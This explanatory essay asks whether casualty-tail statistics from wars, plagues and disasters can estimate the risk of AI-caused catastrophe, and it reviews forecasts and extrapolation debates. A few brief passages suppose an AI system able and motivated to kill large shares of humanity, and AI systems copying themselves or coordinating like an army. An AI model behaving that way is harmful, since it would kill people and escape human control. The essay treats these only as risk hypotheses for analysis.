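# Whether historical death tolls can predict AI-caused catastrophe

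## What a casualty tail is and what carrying it over to AI assumes

Most recorded wars, epidemics, famines and accidents kill few people, and a handful account for most of the deaths. An event's severity is the number of people it kills, as a count or as a share of the population, and the casualty tail is the part of the severity distribution that covers the rare events that kill the most. In many data sets the tail follows a fairly regular curve, so some forecasters extend the curve past the worst event on record to estimate the chance of a worse one. Some have applied this method to artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely it is that AI will kill a large share of humanity.

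People who work on AI already estimate how likely the worst outcome is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nobody can check such a number against earlier cases, and people who look to history for help draw opposite conclusions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity has never gone extinct, so the historical frequency is zero and any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call extinction by AI "an event like no other", for which no set of past cases can supply a probability.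 History is therefore reassuring on the first view but not on the second.

### Rate, severity and the power law

An estimate of how often very large events occur, based on historical deaths, multiplies the number of events a year that pass some modest size by the chance that such an event goes on to reach a much larger one. The machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2023) did this for the whole world in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. In his data, an event of that size has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 10%, so events of the larger size occur about 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The chance of at least one in 25 years is therefore about 5%.

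The "one chance in ten" comes from a power law, a distribution in which multiplying the severity by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. In symbols:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / xmin)^(−a)

Here X is the severity of an event, xmin is the threshold above which the curve applies, and a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the more slowly the probability falls as severity rises. With a = 1, ten times the deaths is a tenth as likely, and a hundred times the deaths is a hundredth as likely. The probability falls by the same factor between one thousand deaths and ten thousand as between a hundred million and a billion. This makes the formula easy to extrapolate, whether or not real events follow it at larger sizes.

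Many papers instead report the density exponent, which describes how thickly the probability lies around each exact toll. For a power law, the density is proportional to x^(−(a+1)), so the density exponent is always one more than the tail exponent. Suppose a paper reports a density exponent of 1.6. The tail exponent is then 0.6, and since 10^(−0.6) is about 0.25, a toll of at least 10x is about 25% as likely as a toll of at least x. Using 1.6 by mistake gives 10^(−1.6), or about 2.5%, which is the ratio of the densities at 10x and x. The tail probability falls less than the density because there are ten times as many possible tolls between 10x and 100x as between x and 10x. The error grows as the tolls being compared get further apart. For a toll a thousand times larger, the correct answer is about 1 in 63 and the mistaken one about 1 in 63,000.

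Real data sets give exponents close to the one in this example. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits power laws to death counts from several public databases. The first four columns below come from that paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Deaths from | Period | Fitted above | Density exponent | Tail exponent | Relative chance of a tenfold toll |
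|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflicts (Peace Research Institute Oslo) | 1946–2008 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Wars (Correlates of War) | 1816–2007 | 3,000 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 23% |
| Battles (Uppsala Conflict Data Program) | 1989–2014 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 23% |
| Earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 31% |
| Storms | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 22% |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 15% |
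| All disasters | 1900–2013 | 5,000 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 33% |

The exponents look similar, but small differences matter when extrapolating to much larger tolls. With the lowest exponent in the table, an event that reaches a given toll has about a 1 in 28 chance of reaching one a thousand times larger. With the highest, the chance is about 1 in 270. Steinhardt's one in ten corresponds to a tail exponent of 1, which is steeper than any in the table. He measured deaths as a share of world population and fitted only events above 1%, so the figures need not agree, but a forecaster still has to pick one. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti report no test of the power law against rival curves, and the terrorist attacks they plotted did not share the pattern.

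If the tail exponent is below 1, the theoretical average toll is infinite, because the huge events add more to the average than their rarity takes away. But a real death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, about eight billion, so the curve has to end at some maximum. The generalised Pareto distribution, a family of tail curves that includes the power law, allows for this through its shape parameter. The curve has no upper limit when the parameter is positive, as with a power law, but if the parameter is negative, the chance of exceeding a toll reaches exactly zero at a finite maximum. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) uses this family in a chapter on violent conflict written with Pasquale Cirillo.

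### Catastrophe and extinction

Forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of people within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament that used this definition and asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) about threats to humanity. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, questions whether any event in recorded history would qualify, since the deaths from the Mongol conquests and the Black Death were spread over decades.

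The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, rather than in the ordinary sense of nobody left alive. That threshold is easier to reach than zero, but still very hard to reach.

The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters when quoting a forecast. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' summary of the results, reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes together and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Quoting the catastrophe figure as the chance of "doom" therefore makes the superforecasters' extinction estimate look nine times as high as it is.

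Other studies define catastrophe differently. Steinhardt allows a decade instead of five years and uses a threshold of 1% as well as 10%. On his own curve, the choice of threshold alone changes the frequency tenfold. A later study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerns "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and also a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. The term "global catastrophic risk" is looser still, and the review *Extinction of the human species* notes that it has no single crisp definition.

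### Base rates, reference classes and priors

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year or per opportunity. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class, and somebody has to choose them. An insurer estimating one driver's accident risk can use all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car, and will get somewhat different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that these answers might differ by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

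The spread is far wider for AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, chose and combined past cases in several ways and got priors for extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. (A prior is the probability that someone assigns before considering the specific evidence about a case.) The adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it worked together for eight weeks, suggests that such a spread comes partly from people drawing on different parts of history. The sceptics, who ended at a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group, who ended at 20%, started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

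The absence of past AI-caused catastrophes does not justify starting estimates from zero, because it is compatible with any probability small enough to have produced none so far. If "start from zero" means a prior of exactly zero, then under the rules of probability no later evidence could raise it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* concedes that "the past can only tell us so much about the future", so the sensible reading is that the prior should be low. The casualty tail seems to offer a way to estimate how low, because a power law assigns some positive probability to death tolls larger than any yet seen.

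### Upward, forward and sideways

Deriving a figure for AI from the historical record requires three extrapolations: from recorded events to events larger than any yet seen, from the centuries that produced the data to a changed world, and from the causes in the record to a new cause.

Extending the curve to larger death tolls assumes that it keeps its shape, so that whatever makes an event grow or stop works the same way at a billion deaths as at a million. Earthquakes illustrate how inaccurate such an extension can be even when data are plentiful. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, Downey fitted curves to about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) matched the common, small earthquakes well but failed in the tail, where it predicted that 33 in a million would reach magnitude 4. The actual number was about 1,800. A second curve with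 a thicker tail fitted all the data, including the largest earthquakes. But when Downey extended it from magnitude 7.3, the strongest in the data, to magnitude 8, it predicted one such earthquake every 43 years, while the United States Geological Survey expects one every 522 years. Downey notes that his model's margin of error is wide enough to include the official figure, but this means that a good fit to hundreds of thousands of events still left a tenfold uncertainty just beyond the range of the data.

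The extrapolation is much longer for deaths. Extrapolating from war data to extinction has produced annual probabilities that the forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes as "astronomically low". How reliable they are depends on whether the curve holds all the way from the deadliest recorded war to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolating from small events to catastrophes in one case, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, the system is purely physical, and physics gives an estimate of the energy at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe.

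Projecting past death tolls forward assumes stationarity, meaning that event rates and severity distributions stay the same over time. This assumption is safer for asteroids than for human affairs, which change from one century to the next. A commenter on another forum post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, objects that the Second World War crossed three or four continents, which no war before 1900 could have done, yet about a third of the Correlates of War data covers wars from before 1900. Averaging over both periods may understate how destructive a modern war can be. It could also overstate today's danger from a cause that has faded, as Steinhardt thinks plausible for famine. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists technology, climate, competition and regulation among the changes that can leave a forecaster without precedent.

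It is also unclear whether catastrophes should be counted per year or per doubling of world economic output. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate per doubling, a decade now should contain many more of them than a decade did in the past. He doubts the data show this, but says he has not analysed them in detail.

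The sideways step is the hardest to defend for AI. It assumes either that the new cause shares a generating mechanism (the process that starts an event, makes it grow and stops it) with the old ones, or that the mechanism makes little difference to the tail. The similar exponents in the table are the best argument for the second possibility. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti suggest that wars and natural disasters may share "subtle similarities in their mechanisms and dynamics". They may, but quite different processes can produce power laws, so similar exponents are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and even weaker evidence about a cause that is missing from the data.

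Narayanan and Kapoor judge a reference class by whether its events come from a process similar to the one being forecast. They place coin tosses at the reliable end of a spectrum, followed by car accidents and then geopolitical events, with extinction by AI far beyond them all. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents all fail as reference classes for AI because none is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. But they allow that the uniqueness of AI is "a matter of degree, not kind", which leaves some room for Steinhardt's argument that base rates are still useful in a changed world because they help to identify what is actually new. Many technologies have appeared and none has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition, so he thinks that being a new technology should not by itself change an estimate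 much. A property that AI shares with past causes of mass death should change it, and he finds several. For example, an AI system can copy itself, like a pathogen, and a group of AI systems could coordinate, like an army.

That historical argument is a reason to take AI seriously as a possible cause of mass death, but it does not supply a casualty tail for AI. A borrowed exponent would describe how the chance falls as the toll rises, once an event has passed the threshold. To estimate a yearly risk, a forecaster also needs the rate at which AI causes such events, which counts of wars and earthquakes cannot provide.

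## The largest shares of humanity killed by past events

### Steinhardt's catalogue

Steinhardt's rate of 0.02 catastrophes a year is based on a list he compiled for *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He wrote a script to collect death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He then calculated each event's death fraction by dividing its toll by the world population when the event began. He left out technological disasters because their tolls were much smaller, and genocides because the war tolls already include many of their victims.

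Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine. Steinhardt kept only the events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%, which left 17. His post divides them into 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a working draft of the post, lists all 17 by name but divides them into 4 wars, 8 famines and 5 epidemics.

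The rate of 0.02 comes from the 11 events that began after 1500. Steinhardt's rate for events that kill 10% of humanity has a weaker basis. He took it from his fitted line, and only two events in his whole table killed a larger share: the Black Death (27.2%) and the Plague of Justinian (14.9%). The deadliest fast event since 1500 in the table is the Second World War, at 3.1%.

The table can be used to check Steinhardt's line, which has a tail exponent of 1. On that line, half of the events that exceed 1% should also exceed 2%. Five of the 17 do, but only two of the 11 since 1500. If the true share were half, two or fewer of 11 would exceed 2% about 3% of the time. The standard estimate of the exponent (the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of x/xmin) is about 1.4 for all 17 events and 2.7 for the recent 11. At 2.7, an event that passes 1% has about a 1 in 500 chance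 of reaching 10%, compared with 1 in 10 on Steinhardt's line. With only 11 events, the estimate is uncertain, and exponents from about 1.3 to 4.4 are compatible with the data. But the once-in-500-years figure depends heavily on two plagues from before 1500.

Those older centuries also have the worst records. Of the 85 larger and smaller events, 51 fall after 1500 and only 29 in the fifteen centuries before, so the apparent rate rises from one every 50 years to one every 10. Steinhardt thinks much of this is reporting bias. The rate seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of event, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. If chroniclers recorded the largest events but missed many that killed 1 or 2% of humanity, the early record overstates the largest events' share of catastrophes, and the fitted line is too flat.

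The line also fits poorly below 1%. It predicts about 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counted 0.08. He suggests that smaller events may be missing from the lists, in which case the line could still be right, or that the true curve may be lognormal. A lognormal curve would also bend downwards for the largest events, making a 10% event rarer than he estimates.

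### How many people the worst events killed

Published death tolls can also be far too high. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe*, reviewed the scholarly estimates for the three worst natural disasters in recorded history and found that Wikipedia's highest figures were often several times too large. Those figures imply that the Black Death killed 44% of humanity. Fabiano considers this nearly impossible and suggests about 10%.

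His estimate rests partly on guesswork. If a third of Europeans died, that was 5.5% of humanity. A similar death rate in the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. Records of the plague in Asia are very scarce, so he assumes that China's death rate was half of Europe's, which adds another 3%. He cites an earlier review by Luke Muehlhauser that estimated 5 to 15%, where the low end is based on the assumption that nobody in Asia died.

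The estimated share of Europeans who died may be too low. Benedictow, in *The Black Death*, puts it at 60%, or 50 million people. With that figure, European deaths alone amount to about 10% of humanity, and Fabiano's allowances for the other regions bring the total to 14% or more. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (2025) gives a similar death rate, 65%, but a toll of 80 million, so the two estimates must be based on very different populations for medieval Europe. Historians also have to infer death rates from indirect evidence, such as the replacement of parish priests in England. According to Asimov Press, those records suggest that 40 to 73% died, although some of the priests may have resigned or fled.

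Estimates for the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, vary more. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) describes a "maximalist" camp that believes it killed a quarter to a half of the Eastern Roman Empire, or 15 to 100 million people, within a few years. Other historians consider this exaggerated, citing inscriptions and lakebed pollen that show no great fall in population. White and Mordechai simulated the outbreak in Constantinople and found that plague spread by rats and fleas could have killed as many people there as the maximalists claim, but over a shorter period than eyewitnesses described. Their results varied so much with the assumptions that they doubt the disease affected every city in the same way.

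The lower estimates are more plausible given how many people were alive. Around the year 500, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East together held about 54 million people, or about 21% of humanity, according to the population data that Fabiano uses. Steinhardt's toll of 39 million would mean that about 70% of them died within eight years. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts the toll at about 19% of humanity, which would be roughly 90% of the region's population. A disease that returns for two centuries can kill that many people because new generations keep being born, but that is a long series of epidemics rather than one fast event. For the first wave alone, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an estimate of 5.6 million deaths, or about 2% of humanity. Even this may be too high, because it applies the death rate of Constantinople,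 probably the worst-hit city, to the whole empire.

Fabiano calculates his own range for this plague, 0.6 to 4.4%, by dividing the deaths up to 750 by the 4.5 billion people born in those two centuries, whereas Steinhardt calculates a death fraction by dividing deaths by the number of people alive at the start.

The 1918 influenza is better documented. Fabiano prefers an estimate of 17.5 million deaths, or 0.9% of humanity, which would drop the influenza from the list of 17. The highest published figure, 100 million, would be 5.3%, but it is double a count of about 50 million, and the doubling was not explained. The later study behind the lower estimate found that any figure above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as censuses around the world failing to reflect the deaths.

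Fabiano reviewed only natural events, so the figures for wars have weaker support. The death rate for the Mongol conquests also depends on how they are dated. Steinhardt's draft attributes 41 million deaths to them between 1206 and 1405, which is too slow for his list of fast events. Economic Principles' *Large Drivers of Life Expectancy Through Time*, a table by an investor, attributes nearly the same number to Genghis Khan's campaigns of 1206 to 1227. If spread evenly, the deaths come to about 0.5% of humanity per decade over the longer period and 5% over the shorter one.

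| Event | Steinhardt's share of humanity | Other estimates of the global share | Share of the region killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 27.2% | Fabiano: about 10%, with a range of 5–15% | A quarter to two-thirds of Europe |
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 14.9% | About 2% for the first wave; up to 19% for the whole pandemic | 20–60% of the Byzantine Empire |
| Mongol conquests, from 1206 | 9.3% | Economic Principles: 10.2% | – |
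| Colonisation of the Americas, 1492–1691 | 5.2% | – | Up to 90% in Mesoamerica |
| Second World War | 3.1% | 4.0% in another list in the same draft | – |
| 1918 influenza | 2.2% | Fabiano: 0.9%, with a highest published figure of 5.3% | – |
| First World War | 1.1% | 1.0% in another list in the same draft | – |

### Regional and global shares

The gap between the last column and the others is widest for the Americas. Mesoamerica lost up to 90% of its people over the sixteenth century, but the 26 million deaths in Steinhardt's draft, spread over two centuries and two continents, come to 5.2% of humanity. Nobody counted the population before 1492, so the toll depends on a guess at its size. Steinhardt lists the whole collapse under wars, although he notes that disease caused most of the deaths. Two of his 11 fast events since 1500, the Mexican epidemics of 1519–1520 and 1545–1548, were part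 of the same collapse.

A death fraction is the share of humanity that an event reaches multiplied by the share of those people that it kills. Europe held about one-sixth of humanity in 1346, so even a plague that killed every European would have killed only about 17% of humanity. The Mexican epidemics could not have killed a large share of humanity either, because most people lived on other continents. The 1918 influenza reached most of the world but killed only 1 or 2% of humanity.

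No recorded event has combined worldwide reach with the death rates of sixteenth-century Mesoamerica. Geography and slow travel partly explain why the global maximum is low, but they would not limit a cause that is present everywhere from the start. Steinhardt argues that an event becomes global either by starting at that scale or by spreading, for example through self-replication or coordination. The regional figures don't show what share of humanity such a cause would kill, however, because Mesoamerica's death rate reflects repeated epidemics of unfamiliar diseases during a conquest.

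### The Toba bottleneck

A larger share of humanity may have died in prehistory. Steinhardt mentions a 97% fall in the human population after the Toba supervolcano erupted in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, but leaves it out of his counts. Researchers dispute both the size of the fall and its cause.

The evidence is that living people are less genetically diverse than they would be if the population had grown steadily, which suggests that it was once much smaller. Geneticists infer an "effective population size", roughly the number of people who passed on their genes, which is usually well below the number alive. The studies Fabiano reviews suggest that the effective population size outside Africa fell by 40 to 90% at some time between 120,000 and 20,000 years ago. He finds modest agreement that such a bottleneck occurred, though some geneticists reject it. A 2018 study he cites accepts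 the bottleneck but argues that its date does not match the eruption.

Even a confirmed bottleneck would be hard to convert into a death toll. This one may have lasted hundreds of generations, and a small group that leaves home and founds a new population produces a similar genetic pattern without anyone dying. Fabiano describes a later bottleneck, around 10,000 BC, that appears only in the male line. War between early settlements may have caused it, or a few victorious men may have fathered most of the children.

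### The argument from the maximum

Excluding prehistory, the deadliest event on record killed between 5 and 27% of humanity, and most people would now choose a figure in the lower half of that range. Some sceptics of AI risk argue that extinction would be several times worse than anything in thousands of years of plague and war, so a high probability of it needs extraordinary support. The forum essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a similar argument, starting from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct. A related argument is that if AI had a real chance of killing everyone, one might expect it to kill 1% or 10% of people more often, and it has done neither.

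Extreme events are rare, as the argument says, but the largest event so far is a poor estimate of the largest possible one. If the next fast catastrophe comes from the same distribution as Steinhardt's 17, it has a 1 in 18 chance of being the largest of the 18, whatever the distribution's shape. At one such event every 50 years, a new record would occur about once in 900 years. The Black Death was a new record, and a forecaster in 1345 who took the previous maximum as a limit would have been wrong within a few years.

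The absence of smaller AI catastrophes is weak evidence too, because systems capable of causing them may be too new or may not exist yet. Some causes also produce few events of intermediate size. For example, only a narrow range of asteroid sizes would kill about a tenth of humanity, while every asteroid above a certain size would kill everyone. An AI system able and motivated to kill 10% of people might likewise be able to kill the rest, though nobody has shown that AI would behave this way.

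### What a record of zero events rules out

Statistics offers a more exact version of the sceptical argument. Suppose that an event has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of seeing none in n years is then

(1 − p)^n

A high p makes a long run of years without an event unlikely. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a run of n such years would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

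Steinhardt's table contains no fast event since 1500 that killed 10% of humanity. Over 500 years, that puts the upper limit on the annual probability of such an event at 3/500, or 0.6%. His own estimate of 0.2% is well below that, and at that rate there was a 37% chance of seeing no such event in five centuries. For events that kill at least a third of humanity, the record is empty for about the last 2,000 years, which lowers the limit to 0.15% a year.

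These limits are looser than they look. An annual probability of 0.6% adds up to 45% over a century, and 0.15% to 14%. Five hundred years without an extinction therefore cannot, on their own, rule out a one in three chance of extinction in the next hundred. (Humanity's survival over its whole existence gives a much tighter limit, though it raises problems of its own.)

The limits are more useful over shorter periods. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade requires an annual probability above 1%. If wars, epidemics and famines had carried that much risk since 1500, humanity would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore good evidence that these causes, at their past rates, carried less risk than that.

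But Hubinger's estimate concerns AI, and the years before AI existed contain no trials of it. Today's general-purpose AI systems are roughly five years old, and for a cause of that age the exact formula allows an annual probability of up to 45%. This is no reason to believe the probability is high. Five uneventful years are too few to distinguish a dangerous technology from a safe one, and the 1,995 years before them help only if the new cause resembles the old ones.

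A defender of the historical approach can reply that the steam engine, electricity and the aeroplane also had no track record at first. The sceptics' best argument here is Steinhardt's observation that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe, because it lets them count technologies instead of years and treat AI as the next in a series that has so far produced no catastrophe.

A longer series is more reassuring. If 100 past technologies were comparable with AI and none caused a catastrophe, the rule of three limits the chance for the next one to about 3%. If only ten were comparable, the limit is 26%. There is no agreed list of comparable technologies, and someone who thinks AI is more like the industrial revolution than a single invention such as the sewing machine will have a short one.

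Technology's clean record also depends partly on how catalogues assign deaths. Ocean-going ships carried European diseases to the Americas, and industrial weapons caused much of the death toll in both world wars, but Steinhardt's table attributes those deaths to epidemics and wars. The table therefore supports a narrower claim, that no technology has killed 1% of humanity without a war, famine or epidemic as the immediate cause. If an AI system helped someone start a war or release a pathogen, the same method would attribute the deaths to the war or epidemic, however many people died.

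## War and pathogen death tolls extended to extinction

Two analysts have used the same database, the Correlates of War, to estimate how likely a war is to kill everyone. One got about 1 in 8,000 a year and the other about 1 in 16 trillion. Almost all of this roughly two-billion-fold difference comes from the curve each analyst used to extrapolate beyond the deadliest wars on record.

### From a power law to 1% this century

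The higher estimate builds on *Only the Dead*, in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars since 1816. On his curve, a war has a 1 in 100 chance of killing at least 10 million soldiers, about as many as the First World War. It has a 1 in 200 chance of killing 30 million and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion, which is everyone alive. The odds fall this slowly because the tail exponent is only about 0.5.

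Braumoeller used one curve for the whole period because he saw no sign that wars were becoming less deadly. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University quotes him as finding "no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of warfare" over the last 200 years.

Stephen Clare, who studies the risk of war between great powers, turned these odds into a probability for the rest of the century. He doubled the chance of extinction to 6 in 10,000 per war because wars also kill civilians. The Second World War, for example, killed about 17 million soldiers but more than 70 million people in total. At the historical rate of about one new war every two years, 38 or 39 wars would start between 2023 and 2099. Clare also considered a "durable peace" scenario, in which changes since 1945, such as nuclear deterrence, make wars 80% less likely to start and halve the chance that a war escalates to extinction.

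| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wars, 2023–2099 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance that a given war causes extinction | 6 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Chance of extinction by war, 2023–2099 | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| Weight given to the scenario | 35% | 65% |

The weighted average is 0.95%, or 0.0124% a year. Clare initially put 65% on constant risk, but at the historical rate of two great-power wars a century, there was only a 21% chance of no such war from 1945 to 2022. Allowing for this long peace reversed the weights.

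Clare had doubts about extending the curve as far as extinction. He could not see how the Second World War could have escalated until it killed every Australian farmer. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of extinction by war this century at 0.1%, partly because they expected Braumoeller's model to fail for wars that large.

The exponent is uncertain too. Clare's co-author Rani Martin found six papers and one book that fit power laws to war deaths, with tail exponents from 0.35 to 0.74. For a war that kills at least 1,000 people, the lowest exponent gives a 1 in 260 chance of killing 8 billion, and the highest gives 1 in 128,000. Only two of the papers tested other curves, and in both, some of those curves fitted the data well. In one of them, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman (2009) found no reason to prefer a power law for wars.

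### Grilo's 111 curves

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2023 that a power law greatly overstates the risk because the tails of real distributions usually eventually fall faster than a power law does. He cited David Roodman's work on solar storms. When Roodman replaced a power law with a generalised Pareto distribution, the estimated risk of a storm as severe as the worst on record fell about a hundredfold.

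Grilo analysed years instead of wars. For each year from 1816 to 2014, he divided the number of combatants who died from fighting, disease or starvation by the world population. To include civilians, he assumed that combatants made up half of all war deaths. On that assumption, war killed 0.3% of humanity in the worst year, so extinction would be about 330 times as severe as that year. He then kept only the worst tenth of the years, about 20, of which 12 fell during the two world wars.

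A computer program fitted all 111 types of distribution in SciPy, a widely used software library, to the logarithms of these death fractions. Grilo multiplied each resulting probability by 10%, the chance that a year falls in the worst tenth. His preferred estimate, 6.36 × 10^(−14) a year, is the median of the results from the 100 closest fits. He used the median to avoid choosing a single curve and to keep a few very high results from dominating the estimate.

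He fitted a power law to these years and got an annual extinction probability of 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's figure. The match is partly luck, because Clare had already reduced his estimate to allow for a durable peace. But it shows that counting years instead of wars does not explain a gap of nine orders of magnitude.

The best generalised Pareto fit gave exactly zero. In this family, the chance that severity X exceeds a threshold u by more than w, once it has passed u, is

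P(X > u + w | X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ gives a tail exponent of 1/ξ when w is large, and a negative ξ ends the curve at w = σ/|ξ|. Grilo's best fit had a negative ξ and ended before reaching 100% of humanity. The estimate of zero therefore comes from where one fitted curve ends, and no war has come close enough to that endpoint to test it.

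Other curves matched the data about as well. Grilo measured the match with R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces. He reported that 102 curves had an R-squared of at least 99.7%, and that their annual probabilities of extinction ranged from 0 to 15.7%. The top figure looks like an error, since multiplying by 10% should keep every result below 10%. In a later comment, he gave a maximum of 8.84% across all his assumptions and 2.95% under his central one. Even so, curves with nearly identical R-squared values gave risks ranging from zero to a level at which humanity would probably have gone extinct within decades.

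### How well twenty years can identify a curve

Clauset, who has studied the statistics of wars and terrorism for 20 years, reviewed Grilo's draft and objected that a high R-squared does not indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data. Grilo's program compared each curve with a histogram, using the square root of the number of data points as the number of bars. About 20 yearly data points give only four or five bars, which many flexible curves can match almost perfectly, giving a high R-squared. Clauset recommended first testing which distributions are statistically plausible, then combining those and re-estimating them on resampled data to see how much the results vary.

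He also warned against reading much into the apparent downward bend at the far end of the data. The largest events are so few that chance strongly affects their pattern, and even data from a true power law will often seem to bend. Grilo replied that the bend is still some evidence of a thinner tail. He argued that if the evidence is noisy, one should rely more on the prior knowledge that deaths cannot exceed the population, so the tail must eventually fall faster. That is true, but the population limit does not determine where the faster fall begins. A power law that held up to seven billion deaths and then dropped away would also be consistent with that limit.

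Grilo took the generalised Pareto seriously because, under extreme value theory, the tails of most distributions approach it above a high enough threshold. Clauset replied that this result holds only in the limit of infinite data, and nobody knows how close the war record is to that limit. Grilo pointed out that a power law has a similar problem, since it allows unlimited deaths. He also acknowledged in a footnote that the theory applies to the death fractions themselves, whereas he had fitted their logarithms.

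Clauset concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo replied that Clauset had himself published a long-range estimate in a scientific journal in 2018, which gave a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years. That is also a bold extrapolation, since a billion is about 60 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, but it is far fewer deaths than extinction would involve. Grilo agreed that his own estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

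### Averaging across curves

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to using the median. If the data barely distinguish between ten possible models of the tail, each has about a 10% chance of being right, and the probability of extinction is the average of the ten estimates. The median can be completely unaffected by one model's high estimate. For example, if the power law has a 1% chance of being right and every other model gives zero, the annual risk is 1% of 0.0122%, or about 1 in 800,000. This is about 20 million times Grilo's estimate.

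Grilo replied that taking the mean ignores the low predictions. The first 33 curves in his ranking averaged about 10^(−13), and adding the 34th, which gave 0.0219%, raised the average more than 50 million times. He did not think one more curve should matter so much. He had quoted the researcher Jaime Sevilla on the weaknesses of the mean, but when he asked Sevilla about this case, Sevilla favoured the mean. Sevilla thought the result showed that the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty, so the priority is to rule it out.

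Greenblatt's argument follows from the rules of probability if the curves are rival hypotheses and each has a sensible weight. Grilo's better defence is that some curves deserve very little weight. He calculated that an annual extinction risk as high as Clare's requires at least a 14.8% chance that a war killing 10% of humanity in a year kills everyone, which he considered far too high. Any power law with a tail exponent below about 0.8 implies a chance at least this high, because under a power law going from 10% to 100% is as likely as any other tenfold increase. But the last survivors of a war would include the people hardest to reach and least involved in the fighting.

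Clare considered 14.8% high but "perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too large. Grilo thought the correction should be much bigger. One of his fitted curves implied a chance of 1.44% and an annual extinction risk of 3.4 × 10^(−7), about 360 times lower than Clare's. Judging whether such chances are plausible seems a more useful way to argue about weights than comparing R-squared values, because people can use evidence about food, distance and shelter, though that evidence comes from outside the record of war deaths.

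Both the median and a simple mean depend on which curves are included, and SciPy's developers did not choose its distributions as theories of war. Adding ten curves with a finite maximum would pull the median towards zero, and adding ten with heavy tails would raise it.

### Years, wars and asteroids

Clare conceded that his estimate was probably too high, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. He objected to treating years as separate observations, because one year of world war is very likely to be followed by another. The seven years of the Second World War are therefore closer to one observation than to seven. Clare suspected that treating years separately and ignoring the effect of modern weapons both biased Grilo's estimate downwards.

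Grilo defended annual shares by pointing out that people are born during long wars. A war that killed eight billion people over a century would not necessarily cause extinction, and the world population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. This is a fair reason to measure deaths against the people alive at the time. But consecutive years are still not independent, so the 20 years in his tail contain less information than 20 independent years would.

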